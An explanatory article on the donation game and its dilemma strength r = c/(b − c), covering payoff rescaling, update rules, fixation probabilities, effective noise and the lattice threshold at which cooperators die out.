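# The Donation Game and Dilemma Strength: When Cooperation Can Evolve

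## What is the donation game, and what does r measure?

The donation game is a two-player model of costly help. A player who cooperates bears a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b > c. A player who defects bears no cost and provides no benefit. Biologists, economists and physicists use the game to study why organisms and people help one another at their own expense, when selection should favour those who accept help and give none back. They analyse it with evolutionary game theory, in which payoffs represent success in reproducing or attracting imitators, to work out which behaviours spread through a population.

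Whether cooperation can spread depends on the cost of cooperating relative to the benefit. A common measure of this is r = c/(b − c), the cost divided by the net gain each player makes when both cooperate. Many authors call r the dilemma strength.

### A special prisoner's dilemma

The donation game belongs to a larger family, the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

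T > R > P > S.

Since T exceeds R, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator. Since P exceeds S, the player also does better by defecting against a defector. Two players who both defect for these reasons get P each, although both would have preferred R. Neither can do better by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Researchers who study repeated play usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

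In the donation game the four payoffs follow from b and c:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = b − c | S = −c |
| Player defects | T = b | P = 0 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, for instance, T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The ordering T > R > P > S holds whenever b > c > 0, and so does the extra condition for repeated play, 2R > T + S, because 2(b − c) is more than b − c. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) starts from a simpler, one-sided decision in which a donor chooses whether to pay c and a recipient gets b or nothing. Two such decisions made at once, one in each direction, produce the table. Research on reputation often keeps the one-sided form because the donor and recipient need never meet again.

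The donation game differs from other prisoner's dilemmas in that defecting saves the same amount, c, against everyone. The gain is T − R = b − (b − c) = c against a cooperator and P − S = 0 − (−c) = c against a defector. This property, called equal gains from switching, is written as R + P = T + S in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024). Cost and benefit are additive, so what a player gives does not change the value of what the player receives.

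The most familiar prisoner's dilemma lacks this property. It has Robert Axelrod's payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) uses for its numerical work. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Changing the units cannot make these gains equal, because adding a constant to every payoff leaves both gains unchanged, and multiplying every payoff by a positive constant keeps one twice the other. No values of b and c can therefore produce this game, so it has no single r. Conversely, *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* proves that the prisoner's dilemma is the only symmetric two-player, two-strategy game that can represent additive donations that leave the donor worse off.

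### The ratio and its names

Two numbers, b and c, still describe the game. Dividing every payoff by b − c leaves one:

- R = (b − c)/(b − c) = 1
- T = b/(b − c) = 1 + r
- S = −c/(b − c) = −r
- P = 0

Mutual cooperation now gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + r and the cooperator gets −r. Dividing the payoffs doesn't change their order, but it can change how fast strategies spread.

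Authors also use the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b or its inverse b/c. Both are equivalent to r, since b/c = 1 + 1/r and c/b = r/(1 + r).

| b/c | c/b | r |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 10 |

When r is close to 0, a cooperator gives up little compared with what the other player gains. At r = 0.02, a cooperator gives up one unit so that the other player gains 51, and defecting against a cooperator earns only 2% more than cooperating would. As c approaches b, r grows without limit. Mutual cooperation then produces almost nothing, and an act of cooperation just moves payoff from one player to the other. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes this limit as a zero-sum game. The hardest case in that paper, c = 0.95 with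 b = 1, corresponds to r = 19. At c = b, r is undefined, and no strategy in the repeated game, however long its memory, can make cooperation a best reply.

When r is negative, the cost of helping is negative, so helping benefits the helper. The dilemma disappears, and the payoffs are ordered as in the harmony game, where cooperating is always the better choice. *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025) puts the boundary between the harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.

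Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, rescaled the payoffs in the same way and described r as the ratio of the costs of cooperation to its net benefits. That year Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, plotted the survival of cooperators against the same quantity, which they called the "cost-to-net-benefit ratio". The name "dilemma strength" came later. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, define it as c/(b − c) and cite a 2015 article on scaling by Zhen Wang, Satoshi Kokubo, Marko Jusup and Jun Tanimoto. That line of work also covers other games, and its general form of dilemma strength is a pair of numbers, one for the temptation to exploit and one for the fear of being exploited. In a donation game both equal r.

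*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) uses the same scale in a different form. It fixes T − R = P − S = 1 and weakens the dilemma by raising R − P. This amounts to dividing the payoffs by c instead of by b − c, so R − P equals 1/r.

Different papers use the same name or letter for different ratios, which leads to errors. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (2026) uses r for c/b because c/b stays between 0 and 1. A value of 0.2 then means b = 5c, whereas r = c/(b − c) = 0.2 means b = 6c. The two ratios are close when c/b is small but far apart when it is large; at c/b = 0.9, c/(b − c) is 9. Hauert and Szabó label the axes of their graphs "cost-to-benefit ratio" although they plot c/(b − c). Doebeli and Hauert equate the condition b > 4c with c/(b − c) < 0.2, but the correct figure is 1/3, and 0.2 corresponds to b > 6c.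 Other parts of the literature use r for genetic relatedness or for the multiplier in group games, so a published threshold is safe to compare only after checking the formula behind it.

### How strategies spread

Classical game theory assumes that players reason their way to a decision. John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped this assumption in the 1970s. They considered a population of players with fixed strategies and let payoff determine reproduction, so that successful strategies spread without any reasoning. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that the same mathematics can describe genetic evolution, in which parents pass strategies to offspring, or cultural evolution, in which people copy those who do better.

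For a very large population the standard tool is the replicator equation. Let x be the fraction of cooperators, π_C their average payoff and π_D that of defectors. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

Cooperators increase when they earn more than defectors and decline when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when one type is rare, because there are few players to copy or few left to switch.

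To use the equation one has to say who meets whom. The simplest assumption is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A player of either type then meets a cooperator with probability x and receives xb on average. The cooperator pays c on top. So π_C = xb − c and π_D = xb, and the difference is −c, or −r in rescaled payoffs, whatever the value of x. The equation becomes

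dx/dt = −r x(1 − x),

and for every r > 0 the fraction of cooperators falls to zero from any mixed starting point.

In this setting, the size of a positive r affects only how fast cooperation disappears. The odds of meeting a cooperator, x/(1 − x), shrink in proportion to e^(−rt), so a decline from 99% cooperators to 1% takes about 9.2/r units of time, or 9.2 units at r = 1 and 460 at r = 0.02. Hauert and Szabó describe this as a discontinuous transition at r = 0, with full cooperation for any negative r and full defection for any positive one.

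The population's average payoff, x(b − c), also falls as cooperators decline. In rescaled units it equals the fraction of cooperators, so it drops from 1 to 0 as they vanish. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, contrasts this with Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which selection raises average fitness. The theorem assumes that each type has a constant fitness, but here a player's fitness depends on the fraction of cooperators.

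### Finite populations and update rules

The replicator equation does not account for chance. In a population of, say, a hundred players, cooperators can die out or prosper by accident, so a model must specify who replaces whom at each step. This specification, called the update rule, matters most when players are on a network and interact only with their neighbours.

Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to replace it, with chances proportional to their fitness. Under birth-death updating, a player is chosen to reproduce with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In a well-mixed population, both rules reduce to the Moran process, a population genetics model in which each birth comes with one death. On most networks, the two rules give different results. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) show this in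 *Mixed updating in structured populations* by blending the two.

Two further rules describe learning. Under imitation updating, a random player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, again with chances proportional to fitness. Under pairwise comparison, the player looks at only one random neighbour. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) places these rules on a common scale according to the information a player uses. Imitation uses the player's own payoff and every neighbour's. Pairwise comparison gives equal weight to the player's own payoff and one neighbour's. Death-birth updating also fits on the scale, with the player ignoring its own payoff and comparing all its neighbours'.

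Pairwise comparison needs a formula for the chance that player x, with payoff P_x, copies player y, with payoff P_y. The usual choice, which Hauert and Szabó adopted, is

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P_x − P_y)/κ]).

The parameter κ (kappa) is the noise. A player copies a neighbour with an equal payoff with probability one half. At κ = 0.1, the value in Hauert and Szabó's simulations, a player copies a neighbour whose payoff is 0.1 higher with probability 0.73, and one whose payoff is 0.5 higher with probability 0.993. The player copies a neighbour whose payoff is 0.5 lower with probability about 0.007. When κ is very large, payoffs have almost no effect and the probability of copying is close to one half.

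Physicists call the expression the Fermi function, with κ corresponding to temperature, and the process resembles their models of magnets. Hauert and Szabó warn that the resemblance is limited, because a change that lowers the local energy in a magnet also lowers the total energy, whereas a player who raises its own payoff may lower everyone else's.

Many authors write β = 1/κ and call it the intensity of selection. Weak selection means that β is close to zero, so the game hardly affects who reproduces or gets copied. Rules based on fitness have a corresponding parameter, w. In the Moran process, for example, fitness is often 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff and w is small under weak selection. Weak selection makes the mathematics tractable, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) also justifies it biologically, on the grounds that most evolutionary changes are close to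 neutral.

Without mutation, a finite population always ends up with only one strategy. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρ_C, is the chance that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors starts a lineage that takes over. If payoffs had no effect, this chance would average 1/N over the N possible starting positions, but it could differ between positions. For a star of seven players, with one hub and six leaves, Brewster and colleagues' formula gives a neutral newcomer under death-birth updating a chance of 1/2 at the hub and 1/12 at a leaf. Birth-death updating favors the leaves instead, with a chance of 1/37 at the hub and 6/37 at a leaf. Under both rules, the average over the seven positions is 1/7.

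Selection favours cooperation if ρ_C exceeds the neutral value, 1/N, or, by another common criterion, if it exceeds ρ_D, the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. Wang and colleagues note that the two criteria coincide under weak selection for the update rules they study. The threshold r* is the value of r at which selection switches between favouring and not favouring cooperation under such a criterion. Simulations of large populations usually yield a different threshold, r_c, at which cooperators die out.

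### The well-mixed baseline

Applied to a finite well-mixed population, these tools give a slightly harsher verdict than the replicator equation. Suppose i of the N players cooperate. A cooperator has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 cooperate. A defector also has N − 1 possible partners, but i of them cooperate. The average payoffs are

Π_C = b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and Π_D = bi/(N − 1).

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, subtract one from the other and obtain

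Π_C − Π_D = −(c + b/(N − 1)).

As in the infinite population, the payoff gap does not depend on the number of cooperators. The new term, b/(N − 1), arises because cooperators cannot donate to themselves, so each has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 2 in a population of four, 1.3 in a population of eleven and 1.03 in a population of 101.

In rescaled payoffs the gap is −(Nr + 1)/(N − 1). It is negative even at r = 0, where helping costs nothing, because helping still raises a competitor's payoff. Cooperation does better only when r is below −1/N, a boundary that rises toward zero as the population grows. The general formula of Wang and colleagues gives the same boundary as a critical b/c of 1 − N, which is negative, so no positive benefit is large enough. According to *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, earlier work derived the equivalent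 condition, −(N − 1)c − b > 0, for well-mixed populations under a variety of update rules and at any strength of selection.

How badly a lone cooperator fares does depend on r and on the noise. Under pairwise comparison the constant gap, whose size is g = (Nr + 1)/(N − 1), makes each step in the population's history equally biased. At every stage the loss of a cooperator is e^(βg) times as likely as the gain of one. Traulsen and Hauert's general expression for the fixation probability then reduces to a geometric series:

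ρ_C = (e^(βg) − 1) / (e^(Nβg) − 1).

In a population of N = 100, the neutral chance of taking over the population is 0.01. Under weak selection (β = 0.001), a cooperator's chance is 0.00999 at r = 0.02 and 0.0095 at r = 1. With β = 1, it is 0.0016 at r = 0.02 and of the order of 10^(−44) at r = 1. All four values are below 0.01, though at small r under weak selection the disadvantage is so small that it is hard to distinguish from chance.

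Song and colleagues found the same result in simulations. They modeled 2,500 players who could exchange a free, non-binding signal before each donation game, and drew r at random between 0 and 0.3. In their well-mixed population, cooperation failed completely unless players sometimes switched strategy at random, and even then it barely rose.

For Doebeli and Hauert, anything that rescues cooperation must bring cooperators together more often than chance would. The payoffs show how much more often. If a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability p_C and a defector's partner with probability p_D, cooperators earn p_C b − c and defectors earn p_D b, so cooperation pays when

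p_C − p_D > c/b = r/(1 + r).

Cooperators earn more than defectors only if their chance of receiving help is higher by more than 50 percentage points at r = 1, or by more than about two at r = 0.02. In a well-mixed population, this difference is zero if the population is infinite and −1/(N − 1) if it has N members. The difference can become positive when players keep the same neighbours or remember one another, and whether cooperators survive then depends on r.

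## When can one ratio replace the two payoffs?

The condition p_C − p_D > c/b contains the two payoffs only as a ratio, so p_C − p_D must exceed the same threshold in every donation game with the same r. Many other results also depend on the payoffs only through their ratio. Under Hamilton's rule for help among relatives, selection favours helping when b/c exceeds the inverse of relatedness. When players meet repeatedly, cooperation can evolve only if b/c exceeds the inverse of the probability of another round. Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* gives comparable rules for reputation, networks and competition between groups.

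In 2009, Jun Tanimoto, who also contributed to the 2015 work on dilemma strength, tested whether the pattern went further by running numerical experiments on donation games. He used three more versions of network reciprocity, in which players interact only with their neighbours, and three more of indirect reciprocity, in which they help according to reputation. In all six, the balance between cooperation and defection depended only on b/c. Berger (2009), in *Simple scaling of cooperation in donor-recipient games*, counted eleven mechanisms that fitted the pattern, Nowak's five and Tanimoto's six, and explained it with a proof a few lines long.

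### Berger's proof

The proof concerns the unit of payoff. Suppose that payoff is food, and that the selection rule, which turns the payoffs of one generation into the strategy frequencies of the next, gives the same result whether a modeller counts the food in grams or in kilograms. Multiplying every entry of the payoff table by a positive constant λ is only a change of unit, so it cannot change the outcome. Now let λ = 1/c, which means measuring payoffs in multiples of the cost:

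R = b/c − 1, S = −1, T = b/c, P = 0.

Multiplying every payoff by λ = 1/c leaves b/c as the only parameter. Choosing λ = 1/(b − c) instead leaves only r = c/(b − c). Two donation games with the same r therefore differ only in the units of their payoffs.

This argument applies to any game and any mechanism, including those based on neighbours or reputation, provided that the selection rule does not depend on the unit of payoff. But changing the unit removes only one parameter. A general prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs. If P = 0, three remain, and rescaling reduces them to two parameters. The donation game needs only one because its equal gains from switching remove another.

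P = 0 is also an assumption. Berger's general form of the donation game gives every player a background fitness f, a baseline of reproductive success independent of the game. He calls the version with f = 0 "purified". When f is positive, the game has three parameters, b, c and f, and rescaling reduces these to two.

### Rules that ignore the unit

In the replicator equation, the ratio r can replace b and c, except that it doesn't determine the speed of change. For example, a game with b = 3 and c = 1 and a game with b = 30 and c = 10 both have r = 0.5. In a well-mixed population, the fraction of cooperators passes through the same values in both games, but ten times as fast in the larger one. A fall from 99% to 1% takes 9.2 units of time with c = 1 and 0.92 with c = 10. Berger treats this as a change of time scale, which is harmless as long as no other process in the model has its own fixed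 rate. If players also switch strategy at random, at a fixed rate of 0.01 per unit of time, the smaller game settles at about 1% cooperators and the larger one at about 0.1%.

Under best-response dynamics, players switch to the strategy with the highest payoff against the current population, and rescaling the payoffs does not change which strategy that is. Rank selection and tournament selection, which are common in genetic algorithms, use only the order of the payoffs, so rescaling does not affect them either.

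Berger adds three criteria for a strategy's success. The first is evolutionary stability, meaning that a few mutants cannot invade a population of players who all use the strategy. The second is risk dominance, which for cooperation requires R + S > T + P. The third, R + 2S > T + 2P, comes from the study of lone mutants in finite populations. All three compare sums of payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant does not change the result. In a one-shot donation game, the last two reduce to −2c > 0 and −3c > 0, which never hold. Nowak applied the criteria to payoff tables that repetition, kinship or some other mechanism had already altered. The entries in those tables are still sums of multiples of b and c, so multiplying b and c by the same positive constant still leaves the result unchanged.

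Proportional selection, also called roulette-wheel selection, gives each player a chance of reproducing equal to its share of the total payoff. Any factor that multiplies every payoff cancels from this share. Tanimoto used this rule, so Berger's proof covers his simulations. But the rule needs positive payoffs, and in a donation game a cooperator among defectors earns −c from each of them. Adding a constant to make all payoffs positive reintroduces f.

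Some versions of pairwise comparison also don't depend on the unit of payoff. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, analyse a rule under which a player copies a neighbour only if that neighbour earned more. The probability of copying is the difference between their total payoffs, divided by the product of the largest difference the game allows per partner and the larger of the two players' neighbour counts. In a donation game, the largest difference per partner is T − S = b + c. On a lattice where everyone has four neighbours, a player copies a neighbour who earned c more with probability c/(4(b + c)), which is 1/16 in both example games.

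### Fixed noise

The Fermi rule, the usual form of pairwise comparison, fails Berger's condition if κ stays the same when the payoffs change. It divides a payoff difference by κ, so κ is itself a payoff and has a unit. Set κ = 1 and consider a player whose neighbour earned c less. The player copies that neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(c/κ)):

- with b = 3 and c = 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27;
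- with b = 30 and c = 10, it is 1/(1 + e^10) ≈ 0.00005.

Although r is 0.5 in both games, players in the smaller game often copy someone who did worse, while players in the larger game almost never do. Raising κ to 10 in the larger game brings the probability of copying someone who did worse back to 0.27.

Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, state that in a well-mixed population, multiplying the payoffs by λ has the same effect as changing the selection intensity β = 1/κ to βλ, whereas adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. Under proportional selection, multiplying the payoffs has no effect but adding a constant does. Scaling the payoffs changes the effective selection intensity under any rule that multiplies the payoff difference by a fixed intensity, with or without an exponential function. One example is the linear copying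 rule that appears beside the Fermi function in *Universality of weak selection* (2010).

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) studies how language models play when researchers multiply all the payoffs by a constant. It compares their play with a calculation for a well-mixed population of 100 players who follow the Fermi rule at β = 0.1. In that calculation, a larger payoff scale is equivalent to stronger selection.

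Berger gives logit choice as an example where the ratio fails. Under this rule, a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to e raised to the power of its payoff. When only two players compete, this is the Fermi rule with κ = 1. Scaling all the payoffs down towards zero makes selection neutral, and scaling them up to very large values produces something close to best response. The same value of r can therefore give any strength of selection between these extremes.

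### Background fitness and weak selection

Background fitness f causes a similar problem. Suppose two players compete to fill a vacant place, with chances proportional to f plus payoff. Both met a cooperator, but one cooperated and earned b − c, while the other defected and earned b. With f = 0, the cooperator wins with probability 0.4 in both example games. With f = 20, the probability is 22/45 ≈ 0.49 when b = 3 and c = 1, and 40/90 ≈ 0.44 when b = 30 and c = 10, because the same f matters less when payoffs are larger. The outcome depends on r and f/(b − c), so for positive f the two games match only if f is also ten times larger in the second.

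When f is very large, selection is weak and both probabilities are just under one half. The defector keeps an advantage in both games, and only its size differs. This is why weak-selection results can depend on the ratio alone, even under rules that fail Berger's condition. To first order, the effect of selection is a small number times a sum of payoffs. Rescaling the payoffs changes the size of that sum but not its sign, and the sign determines whether selection favours cooperation.

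The ratio r determines whether the fixation probability of a single cooperator is above or below the neutral value, but not by how much. In a well-mixed population of 100 under the Fermi rule with β = 0.001, the probability is 0.0095 in the smaller game and 0.0057 in the larger one, both below the neutral value of 0.01.

Altrock and Traulsen also calculate how long a single mutant takes to spread through the whole population, given that it succeeds. The first-order effect of selection on this time depends only on how the payoff gap between the two types changes as one of them becomes more common. In a donation game the gap is constant, so to first order neither b nor c affects the time, which stays at its neutral value of 2N(N − 1) steps, or 19,800 in a population of 100.

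Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, rely on the weak-selection argument when they set c = 1 "without loss of generality" in a model with death-birth updating. Selection favours cooperation in their model when b × (one number) > c × (another), where both numbers depend only on the network. Without weak selection, setting c = 1 would also fix the strength of selection.

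On networks, players may have different numbers of neighbours. Luthi and colleagues show that when a player's payoff is the sum over all its games, even the rule that does not depend on the payoff unit is affected by an added constant, because a player with ten neighbours collects the constant ten times and a player with two neighbours collects it twice. If b = 3, c = 1 and the constant is 1, the probability that the less connected player copies a more successful, better-connected one rises by 0.2. Averaging the payoffs removes this effect, but it also removes any advantage of having many partners. Luthi and colleagues instead subtract from each payoff the minimum that a player can guarantee itself. In a prisoner's dilemma that minimum is P, so the standard donation game, with P = 0, needs no adjustment.

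### Effective noise

Dividing both the payoffs and κ by b − c does not change any copying probability, so under the Fermi rule a donation game has two parameters. They are r, which fixes the rescaled payoffs, and κ/(b − c), the effective noise. In the example with κ = 1, the effective noise is 0.5 in the smaller game and 0.05 in the larger one.

Few papers report effective noise. Most set one of the payoffs to 1 and give κ, so the effective noise at a given κ depends on which payoff they fix. The table shows the effective noise at κ = 0.1 under three conventions.

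| Payoff set to 1 | Effective noise | At r = 0.02 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b − c | κ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | κ(1 + r) | 0.102 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| c | κr | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Hauert and Szabó (2005) set b − c = 1 and κ = 0.1. In *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, Hauert and Szabó (2025) again use κ = 0.1 but divide the payoffs by b, so that b = 1, "without loss of generality". That is correct for the paper as a whole, since they also vary κ over a wide range. However, a single curve at κ = 0.1 is not quite comparable with its 2005 counterpart. The effective noise differs by only 2% at r = 0.02 but by a factor of two at r = 1, and noise shifts the ratio at which cooperators die out.

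Whether a study sums or averages payoffs can matter more. Both of these lattice studies sum a player's payoffs over its four neighbours. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* also uses four neighbours, b = 1 and κ = 0.1, but averages the payoffs. The average is a quarter of the sum, so this is equivalent to summing with κ = 0.4. Two papers can therefore use the same lattice, copying rule, cost-to-benefit ratio and stated noise, and still differ fourfold in effective noise.

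### r, c/b or b/c

The ratios r, c/b and b/c describe a game equally well, so researchers choose whichever is convenient for what they are measuring.

Fotouhi and colleagues compare networks by a critical benefit-to-cost ratio, b*. If b* is positive, selection favours cooperation whenever b/c exceeds b*. If b* is negative, no benefit is large enough, and the network favours spite, in which players harm others at a cost to themselves. Networks that behave similarly can have very different values of b*. For example, a network with b* = 100 supports cooperation very weakly, and a well-mixed population of 101, with b* = −100, supports spite very weakly. Complete bipartite networks fall between these two cases, and their b* is infinite. These networks have two groups, and everyone is linked to all members of the other group and to nobody in their own.

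The inverse, 1/b*, is 0.01, 0 and −0.01 in the three cases. It always lies between −1 and 1, and it rises steadily from networks that strongly promote spite to those that strongly promote cooperation. Fotouhi and colleagues judged it mathematically more suitable but kept b* for their formulas, partly to match earlier papers and partly because b* has a practical meaning, namely how large the benefit must be if helping costs 1. In the three cases, r is about 0.0101, 0 and −0.0099, so it has no break there either.

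*The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* cites this argument for measuring the game itself by c/b, which is monotonic as well as bounded. Boundedness is convenient because a graph that shows r from 0 to 1 omits every game in which b is less than 2c. Monotonicity matters less, because all three ratios rise or fall steadily with one another as long as b > c > 0. The break in b/c appears only where the cost passes through zero to negative values, as when Hauert and Szabó (2025) follow c/b below zero to find out how long spiteful defectors last.

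Using r keeps the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0 in every game, which makes average payoffs comparable across games. If b is set to 1 instead, the payoff for mutual cooperation is 1 − c/b, which shrinks as the dilemma gets harder.

Readers can convert a published graph from c/b to r by relabelling the axis if the selection rule is on Berger's list. Under the Fermi rule with b = 1 and fixed κ, the effective noise is κ/(1 − c/b), which rises with c/b. At κ = 0.1, it is 0.1 when c/b = 0, 0.2 when c/b = 0.5 and 1 when c/b = 0.9. A curve drawn against r with b − c = 1 at the same κ keeps the noise at 0.1 throughout, so the two curves can differ in shape even after relabelling.

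## At what value of r do cooperators die out on a lattice?

A lattice is a regular grid with one player on each site, and each player interacts only with its neighbors. In 2005, Hauert and Szabó simulated the donation game on a square lattice and found that cooperators die out at r = 0.0211, which means cooperation survived only if the benefit was more than 48 times the cost. In other lattice models, the limit is as high as 0.2 or 0.3 because players copy one another differently or have options besides cooperating and defecting.

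### Clusters on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the spatial game in 1992. Their players have no memory and either always cooperate or always defect. In each round, every player plays its eight neighbours and adds up the payoffs. It then copies the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself. All players update simultaneously, so chance enters only through the starting arrangement.

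Nowak and May also set R = 1 and S = P = 0, which leaves T as the only free number. In this game, called the weak prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. These gains would be equal in a donation game, so this is not a donation game and has no r.

Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, show how cooperators hold their ground by working out the payoffs along a straight border between cooperators and defectors. A cooperator in the interior has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. A cooperator on the border has five and earns 5. A defector on the border touches three cooperators and earns 3T. The outcome depends on T:

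- Below T = 5/3, border cooperators earn more than border defectors, who copy them, and the cooperators' region expands.
- Between 5/3 and 8/3, border defectors earn more than border cooperators but less than interior ones. Each border cooperator has an interior neighbour who earns 8, so it copies that neighbour and goes on cooperating. The border stands still.
- Above 8/3, defectors earn more than anyone in the interior, and they advance.

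A cluster therefore survives losses at its boundary because the players inside it score so highly. A lone defector in a population of cooperators earns 8T, the highest score on the grid, and all eight neighbours copy it. The defectors in the resulting block have fewer cooperators to exploit, and for T between 1 and 7/5 the block shrinks back to one site.

In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) re-ran the model 1,000 times on a 100-by-100 grid for each value of T. After 100 rounds, the fraction of cooperators was 0.43 at T = 1.60, 0.21 at T = 1.65 and 0.0002 at T = 1.67. Above T = 5/3, the only clusters of cooperators left were solid rectangles at least three players wide. The corner players in a three-by-three block earn only 3, but they keep cooperating because they copy the centre player, who earns 8. Smaller or more irregular clusters have no such centre, and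 defectors replace them.

In a donation game, cooperators also pay to help defectors. With eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border earns 5b − 8c, a defector on the border earns 3b and an interior cooperator earns 8b − 8c. Under Nowak and May's copying rule, cooperators advance across the border if 5b − 8c > 3b, which means b > 4c, or r < 1/3. Between r = 1/3 and r = 5/3, the border stands still. Both limits are far above 0.0211, partly because players always copy the best performer and straight borders stay straight.

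### The donation game with noise

Hauert and Szabó gave each player four neighbours and joined opposite edges of the lattice so that nobody sat on an edge. They used the rescaled donation game and summed each player's payoffs. They updated one player at a time by pairwise comparison, with κ = 0.1. Their lattices held between 160,000 and a million players. They averaged the results over 10,000 to a million steps, where one step gives each player one chance to switch on average.

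As r approaches 0, the average payoff, which in rescaled units equals the fraction of cooperators, rises to 0.635. More than a third of players therefore still defect even when helping costs almost nothing. As r rises, cooperators decline until they vanish at r_c = 0.02112 ± 0.00002, or a b/c of about 48. Hauert and Szabó state in their conclusion that benefits must exceed costs by a factor of 20, but that corresponds to r = 0.053, well above the value at which cooperators die out.

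The payoffs help to explain why so small a cost matters. Take a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours, and suppose that i of the cooperator's four neighbours cooperate, as do j of the defector's. The cooperator earns i(1 + r) − 4r and the defector earns j(1 + r), so the difference is

(i − j)(1 + r) − 4r.

At r = 0.02 and κ = 0.1, the number of cooperating neighbours almost always settles who copies whom, unless the two have equally many:

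| i − j | Cooperator's payoff minus defector's | Chance that the cooperator copies the defector | Chance that the defector copies the cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.10 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.00008 | 0.99992 |

The cost therefore acts mainly through ties, which go to the defector more than two times in three. The defector also starts one cooperating neighbour ahead, because the cooperator is its neighbour. To tie, the cooperator needs one more cooperator among its three other neighbours than the defector has among its own, and to win it needs two more.

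Cooperators easily meet this requirement on a straight border, where each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and each defector has one. But the first defector to switch to cooperation sticks out from the border. It has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1 − 3r, while the defectors on either side of it now have two each and earn 2 + 2r. Szabó and Fáth point out that random updating creates such irregular borders, which favour defectors. In their simulations of the weak prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours, cooperators died out at a lower T under random updating than when all players updated together.

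### A continuous phase transition

In a well-mixed population, cooperation jumps from everyone to no one at r = 0. On the lattice it fades out. Close to the threshold, Hauert and Szabó found that the fraction of cooperators is proportional to

(r_c − r)^0.57,

with an uncertainty of 0.03 in the exponent. Halving the distance to r_c cuts the fraction of cooperators by about a third. If the exponent were 1, halving the distance would halve the fraction, and the curve would reach zero as a straight line. With an exponent below 1, the curve becomes steeper as it approaches r_c.

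Physicists call this a continuous phase transition and group such transitions into classes by their exponents. The lattice donation game belongs to the directed percolation class, along with simple models of epidemics. Cooperation spreads from neighbour to neighbour like an infection, and it cannot reappear once the last cooperator has gone, because players only copy strategies their neighbours already use. Just below r_c, small clusters of cooperators move among the defectors, splitting, merging and sometimes vanishing. Cooperation persists as long as clusters split often enough to replace those that vanish.

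Near the threshold, clusters influence one another over longer distances, the population takes longer to settle, and random swings become large relative to the number of cooperators left. A small lattice can then lose its last cooperators by chance at a value of r where a large one would keep them. Hauert and Szabó therefore enlarged the lattice from 400 to 1,000 players on a side as they approached r_c.

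Models in the same universality class can have different thresholds. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, compared a two-player game with a three-player game on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 sites on a side. As they raised the sucker's payoff S, cooperators became able to survive at S = 0.038 in the two-player game and S = 0.262 in the three-player game. Both games matched directed percolation at these points. The chance that a single cooperator still had descendants after time t fell as t^(−0.44) in the first and t^(−0.45) in the second, close to the known t^(−0.4505). The exponents identify the kind of transition but not its threshold, so researchers have to measure r_c separately for each lattice and copying rule.

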